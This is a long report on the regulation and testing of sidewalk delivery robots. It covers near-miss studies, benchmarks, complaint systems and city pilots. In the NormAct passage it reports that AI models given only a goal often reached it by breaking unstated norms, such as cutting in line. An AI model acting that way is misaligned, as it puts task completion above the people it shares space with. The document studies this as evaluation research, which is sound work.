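City transport officials and disability groups have asked for much tighter controls than most US states impose. Kingson reports that the National Association of City Transportation Officials wanted the robots "severely restricted if not banned outright" because uncoordinated services could flood the sidewalks. The Toronto Accessibility Advisory Committee called for a ban in *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021), and March of Dimes Canada, a national disability charity, supported it in a letter, *Automated Micro-Utility Devices* (2021). Committee members told the city that sidewalk robots would be another hazard for people with low vision or limited mobility, and for children and older residents.

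The strongest argument for regulating early is that a city can loosen a strict rule more easily than it can remove a service that restaurants and customers rely on. Companies also have less reason to solve accessibility problems once they have permission to operate everywhere.

Early limits can outlast their purpose, though. Toronto's council banned the robots until a provincial trial was in place (Carey, 2021, *Toronto city council votes to ban pavement robots*). The news site MyJoyOnline still listed the ban as current in June 2026. A ban also keeps a city from learning on its own sidewalks whether its fears were justified.

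Companies opposed the ban but not all regulation. One startup called its letter *Robots Improve Accessibility. Regulate Them, Don't Ban Them* (2021). Tiny Mile's robots were already delivering in the city, and its *Toronto Automated Micro-utility Devices Consideration* supported a staff report on how they should operate. By March 2025, Tiny Mile had permission to operate remotely supervised robots in Philadelphia. When companies move to the places with the loosest rules, most of the evidence about robots will come from those places.

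Operators mainly object that local rules that differ from town to town make it expensive to run a service and slow the replacement of delivery cars. Pennsylvania has more than 2,500 municipalities, and no company could negotiate with them all.

In Greater Los Angeles, a robot can cross a city boundary within one delivery, and cities regulate the robots differently. Los Angeles City Council (2025) describes that city's rules on speed, hours, fleet size and sidewalk accessibility. City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines the devices as those whose movements a human operator is "actively and physically controlling". Culver City approved a one-year trial in August 2026, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). LAist reported that Glendale's council asked its staff to draft both a pause and a set of rules with fees.

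Some of these differences cost a company little, because software can change a robot's speed limit at a boundary or keep it off a street after 10 p.m. Complying with Santa Monica's definition is more expensive, because a robot that drives itself in Los Angeles would need a person at the controls in Santa Monica. Different rules on width, lights or warning sounds would be even more expensive, since they might require different robots.

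The patchwork argument is therefore a good reason for statewide rules on equipment, insurance and reporting, but a fairly weak one against local limits on where robots go, how many there are and where they stop. A state could set the first group of rules and leave the second to cities, but Pennsylvania has kept control of nearly all of both.

Whether fewer restrictions would make deliveries safer depends on what the robots replace. Jonas Pierce of Coco told Culver City's council that it made no sense to use a two-ton car to carry a one-pound burrito less than a mile. He is right about the car, because it can kill people and a small robot almost certainly can't. But if the burrito would otherwise have gone by bicycle, the robot removes much less danger from the road and still takes up room on the sidewalk. Even when the robot replaces a car, some of the benefit goes to people on the road,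 while pedestrians bear the inconvenience.

Companies have not always waited for permission. Starship told Kingson in 2021 that it operated only where a law explicitly allowed its robots, because it didn't want to set a precedent "that you just show up". But five years later, the Glendale councillor Ardy Kassakhian said of the robots there that "no one asked us for permission".

A city that wants detailed rules also has to pay for them. Miami-Dade's proposal included speed limits of 8 miles per hour on sidewalks and 6 in busy areas, right of way for pedestrians, and fines of $250 to $500. Commissioners were due to vote on 17 November 2026, but then learned that the program would cost more than its fees would bring in, which the county's code forbids, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026). At the $4 per robot per day that West Hollywood charges,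 100 robots would bring in $146,000 a year, which might pay for an inspector or two. A county with only a few dozen robots would struggle to fund even that, although rules are easiest to change while there are so few.

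## Testing whether a robot behaves acceptably

A law requiring robots to yield is of little use unless somebody can check whether they do. Counting collisions isn't enough, because they are fairly rare and most bad behavior never leads to one. Researchers have therefore timed near misses on real paths, scored robots in simulated buildings, and asked people to rate a robot that had just passed them. They have also tested whether AI models follow unstated norms.

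### Timing near misses

Traffic engineers often grade near misses by post-encroachment time (PET), the seconds between one traveler leaving a point on the path and another reaching it. Suppose a robot crosses in front of a walker who is 4.2 m from the point where their paths meet and is moving at 1.4 m/s. The robot clears the point after 2.0 seconds. The walker arrives after 4.2 / 1.4 = 3.0 seconds, so:

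PET = 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 second

Anyone with a camera and a clock can measure post-encroachment time (PET), the time between the robot leaving a point and the walker reaching it, without the company's help. But PET ignores weight and speed, so a one-second gap behind a 35 kg robot counts the same as one behind a truck. PET also depends on what the walker does. If the robot leaves the point at 2 seconds and the walker slows down and arrives at 3.6 seconds, PET rises to 1.6 seconds and the encounter looks safer, although the robot did nothing differently. And a robot that stays on a curb ramp never leaves the point, so PET can't be calculated for the kind of obstruction Emily Ackerman met in Pittsburgh.

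In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues used PET to study Starship's robots on Northern Arizona University's campus. They mounted cameras about ten feet up at ten busy sites for five days in the fall of 2021, then reviewed 187 hours of video from around mealtimes and class changes. Two reviewers looked for cases where a robot and a person crossed the same spot within about five seconds of each other. After excluding people who had approached a robot on purpose, they had 201 encounters.

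They called an encounter dangerous if the PET was 1.5 seconds or less, moderate if it was up to 3 seconds, and normal if it was longer.

| | Dangerous | Moderate | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 38 | 54 | 77 | 169 |
| Cyclists | 2 | 12 | 9 | 23 |

The other nine people were traveling in some other way, such as on an e-scooter.

Twelve of the encounters with pedestrians had a PET of zero. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?* counts all 12 as collisions. The research report is more careful, because a zero could also mean that part of someone's body was directly above the robot, which is quite possible with a knee-high machine. The true number of collisions may be lower than 12.

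Judging by the traffic counts at each site, robots passed the cameras an estimated 3,000 times or so in the reviewed video. That would mean about one pass in 15 led to an encounter, and about one in 75 led to a dangerous one. These were some of the busiest paths on campus, so rates elsewhere were probably lower.

"Dangerous" may also be too strong a word. Gehrke and colleagues took their limits from earlier research that included a study of cyclists and turning cars in Montreal, and they call the choice "somewhat subjective and arbitrary". People on a crowded path probably often cross within a second and a half of one another without feeling endangered. Measuring the time gaps between pedestrians at the same ten sites would have shown how unusual the gaps around the robots were.

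### Crossing, overtaking and narrow paths

Gehrke and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find which encounters had the shortest gaps. Head-on encounters tended to be less severe than those in which the person and the robot crossed paths or traveled in the same direction, probably because people could see the robot coming and adjust in time.

The risk also depended on who reached the shared spot first. In an encounter that wasn't head-on, and in which the first to arrive didn't swerve, the model's estimated chance of danger was 7 percent if the person arrived first and 30 percent if the robot did. This fits the university's summary that most of the serious conflicts involved a robot crossing in front of a pedestrian or overtaking one.

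However, part of the difference may come from how each side reacts. A robot tends to stop when somebody crosses in front of it, which lengthens the gap, whereas a person may willingly walk close behind a robot that is already leaving. In 28 of the dangerous encounters with pedestrians, the robot arrived first, and in half of those the pedestrian took no evasive action. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that these people either hadn't noticed the robot or had judged that it wouldn't hit them. Those who hadn't noticed it were in some danger, but the others may have known that it would be gone by the time they reached its path.

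The link with narrow paths is weaker than the university's summary implies. The two sites with paths less than 10 feet (3 m) wide had only three of the 38 dangerous encounters with pedestrians. Fourteen happened at a site where three other paths joined one more than 20 feet (6 m) wide. Junctions look more important than width in these counts, though neither factor stayed in the final statistical model. The narrowest path was 2.1 m wide, so the study can't show what happens on a 1.2 m city sidewalk.

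The published tables also indicate who gives way. Of the 169 pedestrians, 113 (67 percent) did something to avoid the robot, and 105 of them swerved. In Marohn's much smaller count in West Hollywood, the figure was 64 percent. People and robots together made about 72 complete stops and 131 swerves. Pedestrians and cyclists made only three of the stops and 114 of the swerves, which leaves roughly 69 stops and 17 swerves for the robots. So the robots mostly braked and the people mostly went around them, much as in the English street videos. These figures leave out anyone who stepped aside well in advance, because the reviewers recorded only gaps of five seconds or less.

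### Whose comfort counts

A one-second gap may bother some people and not others, so Gehrke and colleagues also surveyed people at the university. They used tablets to show respondents encounters from the viewpoint of a pedestrian or cyclist who has to dodge an oncoming robot. Each encounter had one of two PETs, and respondents rated their comfort on a five-point scale.

Respondents were generally more comfortable sharing a path with robots as pedestrians than as cyclists. Frequent users of robot delivery tended to be more comfortable with dodging a robot, while people who had changed their path because of one were less comfortable. Using the service may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may be more likely to use it. Either way, a company that tests its robots' behavior on its own customers will probably get a better rating than it would from people who only share the sidewalk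 with them. The Arizona study used a convenience sample from a campus that had had robots on it for more than two years, so its respondents may also be relatively tolerant.

### A score that rewards arriving

Field studies can test only robots already on the street. In a simulator, engineers can run thousands of trips with a new planner before using it around people, but they need a formula for deciding which planner did best.

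Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, describe a 2025 competition that included a contest in navigating among people. Each team's software drove a simulated robot through realistic homes, offices and shops containing up to six simulated people. The organizers ranked the teams by this score:

total = 0.4 × success + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × personal-space compliance

- Success is the share of trips that end within 0.2 m of the goal.
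- Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's actual path, averaged over all trips. A failed trip counts as zero.
- Personal-space compliance is the share of time during which the robot is at least 0.5 m from everyone.

Take two imaginary robots that reach their goals equally often:

| | Success | Path efficiency | Personal space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
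| Direct robot | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.855 |
| Considerate robot | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.834 |

The direct robot wins, although it spends a fifth of its time within half a meter of somebody, ten times as much as the considerate one. The considerate robot loses because its paths are about 50 percent longer than they need to be, and the formula weights efficiency and personal space equally. If the organizers had used weights of 0.25 for efficiency and 0.35 for personal space, the considerate robot would have won narrowly. Whoever sets the weights decides how much delay a stranger's comfort is worth, as an engineer does when tuning a planner.

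In the actual results, the winning team scored 70.2 out of 100 and the organizers' baseline system scored 62.5, but both had a personal-space score of 86.3. The winner's whole advantage came from arriving more often and by shorter routes. A team called MW had the best personal-space score in the final round and the lowest collision rate, but only the seventh-highest total.

A high personal-space score alone is weak evidence that a robot behaves acceptably, because a robot can avoid crowding people by staying far away from them. In the preliminary round, the team with the highest score, 92.1, reached its goal on only 19 percent of trips.

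Even the winning robot hit a simulated person on 32.4 percent of its trips. The organizers published this figure but left it out of the scoring formula, so a collision lowers the score only if it keeps the robot from reaching its goal or worsens its result for personal space. On a sidewalk, hitting someone on about one trip in three would be intolerable. A driving examiner fails anyone who hits a pedestrian, regardless of how well they do on the rest of the test. A test for robots could likewise set minimum standards for collisions and personal space, and use speed only to rank the robots that meet them.

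### Real robots in a laboratory

Good results in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) had meant to include planners trained by trial and error, but most of those trained with social penalties performed badly in the real world. They instead tested eight planners of a more conventional kind on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory in Turin.

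The test area was only 4 by 5 m. Volunteers walked through eight situations with the robot, such as passing it in a hallway, crossing its path or coming out of a narrow passage as it turned in. The robot ran each planner five times in each situation, for 320 runs in all. The 30 volunteers then rated the robot from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness and how well it anticipated people, without knowing which planner was in use.

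The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. The other 42 were:

- 24 runs in which it took longer than 60 seconds
- 8 collisions with the surroundings
- 7 collisions with a person
- 3 failures of the navigation software

The robot was therefore much more likely to get stuck than to hit somebody, though its top speed of 0.6 m/s was less than half of walking pace.

A robot can finish its trip without behaving well. In the hallway, a planner that treated people as plain obstacles succeeded in all five runs and took the shortest path, but its average rating was 1.75. Another planner looked further ahead and had an extra penalty based on Helbing and Molnár's model of how pedestrians repel each other. It also succeeded every time, and its rating was 3.85. Its path was about 9 percent longer, but it arrived slightly sooner.

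The narrow turn shows that distance from people can be a misleading measure of how acceptably a robot behaves. The most cautious planner kept an average of 0.83 m from the nearest person, more than any other planner. But it failed in four of its five runs because it stopped in the middle of the turn just as a pedestrian appeared, blocking the corner. Volunteers gave it 3.6 for safety but 1.0, the lowest possible mark, for naturalness. Some of the best-liked planners spent a lot of time very close to people in tight spaces. Trepella and colleagues conclude that people care about more than distance.

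In one test situation, similar to the deliberate blocking that robots meet on the street, a volunteer kept trying to get in the robot's way while staying about 50 cm from it. The robot still reached its goal in 37 of 40 runs. A protester or a group of children would be harder to get past because they wouldn't have to stay that far away.

Each combination was run only five times. After Trepella and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant difference in the ratings was the cautious planner's low naturalness score in the narrow turn. The two-point gap in the hallway is therefore only suggestive. The volunteers were all between 20 and 40, and three-quarters of them were men. Wall cameras gave the robot everyone's position to within millimeters, so the runs tested how it planned but not whether it could detect people.

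### Norms that nobody mentions

Besides passing people smoothly, a robot has to recognize when a norm applies even if its instructions don't mention it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in AI models that make plans from images. It measured norm compliance, the share of trials in which a model's actions respect the norm that applies, separately from task completion.

The test uses 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In one task, the model has to collect a toy from a pickup point where people are already waiting in line. In another, it has to reach a trash bin across a road with a crosswalk in view. The model can reach its goal politely or rudely in every scene, and the instruction gives only the goal. The model sees the scene from its own position and chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to somebody or waiting.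 Only its actions count, so a model that writes about politeness and then cuts in line still fails.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene under three conditions: no hint, a general reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and a statement of the exact rule. Each condition had 1,650 trials.

| | Goal reached and norm followed | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
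| No hint | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| General reminder | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| Rule stated | 50.6% | 63.8% |

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. In nearly half of the trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. A general reminder that didn't state the rule helped a lot, so the models had evidently learned many of these norms but didn't apply them unprompted.

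Stating the rule reduced failures to recognize the norm from 47.3 percent of trials without a hint to 12.5 percent, but cases in which the model sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent. In one task, a friend asks the model to help find a ball, which is in a private bedroom. A model that knows it mustn't go in may give up, even though it could tell the friend where the ball is. Giving up in this way is a little like the freezing robot problem.

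### Describing the scene

Using Gemini 3 Pro alone, Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of help.

| Help given to the model | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint written by a small AI model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
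| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving the model norms retrieved from a database of more than 150,000 entries hardly helped. Giving it a person's description of what mattered in the scene, such as several people standing in an ordered line near the pickup point, tripled compliance. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's main difficulty is picking out what matters in the image, not a lack of general knowledge about norms.

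This is probably right, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene, so the search may have missed the right norm even if it was in the database. Some of the descriptions also nearly give away the answer. The one for the bedroom task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open. A plain description would mention only the bedroom and the open door.

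The small model's hint is perhaps the most promising result for robots. The model has only about 2 billion parameters and writes the hint from the camera image and the goal, without a person's help. It named the right norm in 67 percent of all scenes, but in only 34 percent of scenes with a queue.

### Queues, crossings and giving way

Four of the 11 tasks are closest to what a delivery robot has to do. The figures are averages for the three models.

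| Norm followed | No hint | General reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Using the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Letting an elderly person rest first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

The task behind the seemingly excellent giving-way result has little to do with yielding on a sidewalk. The model's goal is to take a toy bear in a yard with somebody nearby, and it complies if it speaks to that person before taking the toy or never goes for the toy. A robot could learn from this test that it may drive at somebody after saying "excuse me".

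Queueing and crossing the road are much closer to sidewalk work, and the models did worst on these two tasks once they were given the rule. Even when instructed not to cut in line, they joined the end of the queue less than a third of the time. To follow that instruction, a model also has to work out who is in the line, which end is the back and how to get there. Fang and colleagues' queueing system, built for this task, chose a valid position in about 90 percent of its recorded scenes. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a robot may queue better with specialized software than with a general model and a reminder of the rule.

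These results come from simulated scenes and short plans made of ready-made actions, so they leave out noisy sensors, the details of steering and people who change their minds. Each model attempted each scene only once per condition. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact percentages may already be out of date, though the method is likely to stay useful for longer. A test that scored only whether the delivery arrived would have counted those 779 rude trials as successes.

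### When people disagree about the right answer

Testing social behavior requires someone to judge what happened in a scene, and people don't always agree. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 clips from robots that people steered remotely through crowds on a university campus. Each clip lasts 2.5 seconds and shows six or seven people on average. The researchers wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving, and whether they and the robot were affecting each other's paths. At least five people answered the questions for each clip.

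An AI model's score on each question was the share of people whose answer it matched. Suppose three of five people think that a pedestrian is making way for the robot and two don't. A model scores 0.6 if it agrees with the three and 0.4 if it agrees with the two. It can score 1 only on questions where everyone gives the same answer.

| Agreement with people | Positions | Movement | Social questions | All |
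|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini, the best AI model tested | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but it did slightly worse than simple rules based on pedestrians' tracked positions. It was also further from the best possible score on questions about positions than on social questions, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models have trouble picking out the relevant facts. Munje and colleagues also found that giving models more information about the scene brought their choice of where to drive next closer to the human operators' choice. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well beat the rules.

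The top row is more likely to stay true because it depends on people and not on any model. Even someone who always picked the most popular answer would agree with other people only 74 percent of the time. A test that accepts only one answer when people are split three to two will sometimes fail a robot for a view that many bystanders share.

Munje and colleagues deal with this by dividing each score by the share of people who chose the most common answer. If people split three to two, the minority answer scores 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and if they split four to one, it scores 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A city could grade a robot's conduct similarly, penalizing it heavily for behavior that nearly everyone finds rude and lightly for behavior that people disagree about.

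### Rare events, adaptable people and fleets

Cai and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way to evaluate robots like these for real use. The five tests also differ in what they fail to measure.

| | Rare events | People who adapt | Local customs | Fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses in Arizona | One week of video | Yes, but their dodging improves the result | One campus | Many robots, timed one at a time |
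| Simulated competition | Only those the designers include | Simulated people avoid collisions by formula | Not tested | One robot |
| Laboratory runs in Turin | 320 runs | Yes, within their instructions | 30 Italian volunteers | One robot |
| Unstated norms | Only those in the 11 tasks | Hardly | A fixed list of norms | One robot |
| Questions about clips | 60 clips | Recorded people can't react to a different choice | One campus | One robot |

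Rare failures are hard to find by testing. As a rule of thumb, if a robot completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/n with about 95 percent confidence. Even 320 perfect runs would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 1 percent. Starship's robots make about 125,000 road crossings a day, so a fault that appears once in a million crossings would turn up roughly every eight days, but no laboratory would find it by chance. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, which draws on videos that people have posted online, notes that developers find it hard to anticipate the problems robots will meet on real streets. Companies' robots cover far more ground in daily operation than in any test, but the companies decide what to record.

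Testers can stage the rare events they already know about. They could send a wheelchair user toward a ramp with a robot on it, or put a freshly cleaned glass panel across the robot's route. Sixty trials of one situation without a failure would show that the robot gets it wrong less than about 5 percent of the time. This is a modest guarantee, but staging the situation is much better than waiting for it to come up in a week of video.

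People who adapt to a robot make it look better than it is. Trepella and colleagues told their walkers to treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision. This makes the runs easier to compare, but people on a street usually move earlier than that. A tester could run each situation twice, once with walkers who hold their course as long as it's safe and once with walkers who move as they like. If the robot does well only in the second set, it is relying on people to adapt to it.

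Local customs affect how terms such as friendliness are defined. In Turin, friendliness included keeping to the right in a corridor, so the same robot would seem ruder where people keep left. A city could easily repeat the ratings with its own residents, since Trepella and colleagues needed only 30 people. It should recruit bystanders as well as customers, and include children, older people and wheelchair users, because a group of walkers aged 20 to 40 can't represent them.

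Fleets have been tested the least. According to Northern Arizona University, cities have asked the researchers how many robots a downtown can hold before they cause problems for pedestrians. Tan and Guan built a simulation to help planners decide whether robots need their own strip of sidewalk or just better rules. They based it on the 201 encounters from Arizona and ran more than 5,000 scenarios with different sidewalk widths and numbers of pedestrians and robots. This is a sensible start, but the narrowest sidewalk they simulated is 1.8 m wide and the narrowest path in the Arizona data was 2.1 m, so the results for the tightest sidewalks are extrapolations.

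The data also cover only one robot and one person at a time, not groups of robots like those that wait outside restaurants in Chicago. To test the effect of a group, someone would have to send several robots to the same door at dinner time and measure how much sidewalk they leave clear.

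## Complaints, incident data and enforcement

Researchers watch robots for hours or days, but bystanders share the sidewalk with them all year. A city therefore learns most of what it knows about its robots' manners from people who take the trouble to complain, and from the companies. Six things have to happen before a complaint improves a robot's behavior:

1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. They find out whose robot it was.
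3. They report it to someone who can act.
4. An authority decides whether the company is at fault.
5. The authority imposes a sanction, or the company changes its software or its instructions to operators.
6. Somebody checks that the change worked.

### Ten phone calls in Philadelphia

Li Gordon-Washington, a Philadelphia resident, got about halfway through these steps after an Avride robot scratched her leg in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reports that the robot bumped into her from behind and kept moving toward her until the light changed and she could walk away.

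She had no trouble noticing the problem or identifying the robot. Avride puts a QR code and a phone number on its robots, though these are little use to a blind pedestrian, or to anyone once the robot has driven off. But when robots appeared in Glendale, California, councillors didn't at first know which company was supplying them, MyJoyOnline reports.

Reporting the bump took her about ten calls and half a day. The person at Uber's support line didn't seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, although she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau called the case "a first" and sent her to the parking authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not its robots. A dispatcher at 311, the city's non-emergency line, suggested a police report.

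The right office for complaints was PennDOT, the state transport department, which accepts them by email. Companies must also report incidents to PennDOT within 24 hours, and Avride had reported this one. PennDOT said it was the first robot incident officially reported in Pennsylvania. However, the 2021 trial in Pittsburgh had recorded a collision with a seated café customer, so either nobody reported that collision to the state or the state didn't count it.

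Avride said its robot had made "minor contact" while finishing a turn and that the company had already taken measures to make a repeat less likely, but it didn't describe them. It also told the newspaper that it had no public figures on incidents or complaints in any of its cities, so outsiders can't tell whether the measures worked.

No federal agency has taken responsibility for sidewalk robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested contacting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which replied that a sidewalk robot isn't a motor vehicle.

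Complaints can be lost at each step of reporting, and these losses compound. Suppose half of the people obstructed by a robot can tell whose it is, a fifth of those report it, and half of the reports reach the right office. The authority then hears about 5 percent of cases (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). These shares are made up, but people will usually give up if reporting a bump takes ten calls.

### Chicago's pilot

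Chicago has the best-documented pilot program for managing these robots. Its City Council approved the program in September 2022, building on a Starship trial at the University of Illinois Chicago, according to Grocery Dive. Under the terms in the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022), a company needs a non-renewable two-year permit and may operate only in zones that the permit rules specify. The city's licensing and transport departments run the program together.

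The transport commissioner promised to assess whether the robots could work "safely and effectively without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". That is a demanding standard because a robot can inconvenience people without injuring anyone. To apply it, the city would need information on blocked sidewalks as well as injuries.

Coco received its Chicago license in November 2024, and Serve received one in September 2025. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that the permit requires both companies to report injuries. By February 2026, each company had about 50 robots in the city, and neither served the South Side, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). The pilot program ends after May 2027 unless the council acts.

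Chicago's transport department told WBEZ that it and the licensing department review monthly reports from the companies (*Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots*, 2026). The licensing department declined an interview. The city doesn't appear to have published those reports or the assessment it promised in 2022.

A Chicago Tribune article carried by Government Technology gave some 2025 figures. Coco and Serve reported just a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk driving. In a few of them, the robots seem to have suffered the harm rather than caused it. A Coco robot was recovered from a canal in July, and people flipped three Serve robots in December.

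The Tribune also reported on a man who said he tripped over a Serve robot while running for a bus and needed stitches. Serve said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim for him. Serve and Coco say they review video after a safety report, so in a dispute like this the company holds the best evidence and the city has to ask for it.

### Josh Robertson's petition

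Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident, liked the robots until his family had to step aside for one during a walk. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition, hoping for 250 signatures, for the city to pause the program until it has released safety and accessibility findings, held a public hearing and set clear rules (No Sidewalk Bots, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, 2025). Signers can also describe an incident. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* gave the first count of those descriptions.

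| Date | Signatures | Incident entries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Over 800 | Not given | CBS News |
| 8 December 2025 | Over 2,350 | Over 350 | Axios |
| 12 February 2026 | Over 3,400 | About 850 | WBEZ Chicago |
| 17 February 2026 | Over 3,600 | Over 900 | No Sidewalk Bots |
| 20 March 2026 | About 3,700 | Not given | WBEZ Chicago |
| 4 May 2026 | Over 4,300 | Over 1,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
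| June 2026 | About 4,400 | Not given | MyJoyOnline |

The number of signatures on the petition nearly tripled in about two weeks around the start of December. The petition had just been on television, which probably explains the increase better than any change in the robots. A petition's count also never falls, even if the robots improve, and it leaves out people who like them.

The incident entries are more informative, but they mix different kinds of complaint. Robertson told CBS News that the biggest theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. Other entries describe collisions, and some people used the field to express worries about surveillance. Nobody outside the campaign appears to have checked the entries or removed duplicates.

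By 8 December the petition had collected at least 350 entries, while the companies reported a handful of incidents for the whole year. Both sides could be reporting honestly, because the petition's form covers events that the permit's injury-reporting rule does not, such as a robot making someone with a walker turn back without hurting them. If the city relied on injury reports, it would learn very little about the inconvenience it had promised to assess.

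### What the aldermen did

Alderman Daniel La Spata, who represents one of Chicago's 50 wards on the City Council, asked 1st Ward residents whether delivery robots should expand there. *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (La Spata, 2026) reports that hundreds responded and 83.7 percent of them strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata announced that neither company would expand further into the ward, but he let Coco keep the small area where it already operated.

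People who dislike the robots are more likely to answer such a survey, and a ward has roughly 55,000 residents, so the result isn't a good estimate of what the whole ward thinks. It does show that a substantial group objected strongly, and an alderman may reasonably act on that. Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was an early testing ground, told Axios that he had received only "a handful of questions" about the robots.

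In December 2026 Serve expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The expansion gave residents a service they had lacked, but it came with only about five months of the program left and, apparently, still no published assessment. The council may therefore have to decide the future of a larger service on much the same public evidence as before.

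### How far to trust 311

In December 2025 Chicago added a delivery robot category to 311, which residents can use by phone, website or app. People no longer have to work out which agency is responsible, which was one of the obstacles Gordon-Washington met. Robertson's campaign told its supporters to use the new category. The city doesn't seem to have announced how many complaints it has received, and the press coverage of the petition gives no figure. Chicago publishes a dataset of requests made to 311, so anyone could count the robot complaints if the dataset includes the new category.

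A count of robot complaints made through Chicago's 311 system would need careful handling. Auditors interviewed city staff and five aldermen's offices and gathered more than 100 public comments for the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026). They looked at complaints about things like potholes, graffiti and stray animals, not robots, but robot complaints go through the same system.

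The auditors found that a complaint's status can be misleading. Residents saw complaints marked "completed" when nobody seemed to have done anything, or "no cause" when the problem was still there. In one case, the transport department hadn't filled a pothole because of road construction. Staff recorded the reason in a note that the person who complained couldn't see.

The software is supposed to combine duplicate complaints, for example when their addresses match exactly, but it often fails. Departments handle the remaining duplicates differently. Transport crews cancel them or mark them "problem already addressed", while building inspectors and animal control mark them "no cause". A "no cause" label can therefore mean that the complaint was wrong or that somebody else had made it first.

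Complaints about robots would be harder to count and verify because robots move. If ten people at different addresses on one block reported the same cluster of robots, the system might count ten problems. If three robots blocked the same restaurant door on three evenings, it might combine the reports into one. An inspector who arrived the next day would find an empty sidewalk and could easily label the complaint "no cause" even if it was true.

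Residents and aldermen's staff described 311 to the auditors as a "black hole". Some people said they used it less because they couldn't tell what happened to their complaints. A fall in robot complaints could therefore mean the robots had improved or people had given up. The auditors also repeated an earlier warning that a city that waits for complaints may neglect communities that complain less. If few complaints come from Chatham next spring, the city shouldn't assume that people there are happy with the robots.

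The city has only two employees who could study such patterns, and they serve more than 40 departments. The city accepted much of the criticism and agreed to work on a separate "duplicate" label.

How quickly someone responds to a complaint also matters. La Spata's newsletter also described a proposed ordinance to send 311 complaints about cars in crosswalks, bike lanes and bus lanes to nearby parking officers in real time. It had passed a committee and was about to go to the full council. A robot is easier to move than a car, since a remote operator may be able to do it in seconds. 311 could forward complaints straight to the company's control room and log the response time. An operator could then move a robot off a curb ramp while the person who needed the ramp was still there.

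### Few complaints in Santa Monica

Coco runs 50 to 100 robots in Santa Monica, about as many as the two companies had in all of Chicago in early 2026. Trevor Thomas, who manages Santa Monica's program, told Next City that he occasionally hears from somebody "treated brusquely" by a robot, but such complaints are "pretty infrequent".

The robots may behave better in Santa Monica, where the rules require a person to be in control of each one. Residents have also had time to get used to Coco. But Thomas gave no number, and he can count only the complaints that reach the city. People may complain to Coco instead, or not at all. Chicago would probably have appeared to have few complaints too if Robertson hadn't set up a form.

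### Friendly answers in San José

In fall 2021, students in San José followed Kiwibots for 12 hours, nine downtown and three at a shopping mall, and surveyed 82 people on the street. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that more than 90 percent of respondents reacted positively to the robots and more than 80 percent felt safe or very safe around them.

The students observed that the robots often stopped and started, seemingly at random, which confused people. Pedestrians usually walked around the robots, and the robots went around people far less often. The students saw close calls with people, dogs, cyclists and cars, but no collisions. The robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders got them moving again each time.

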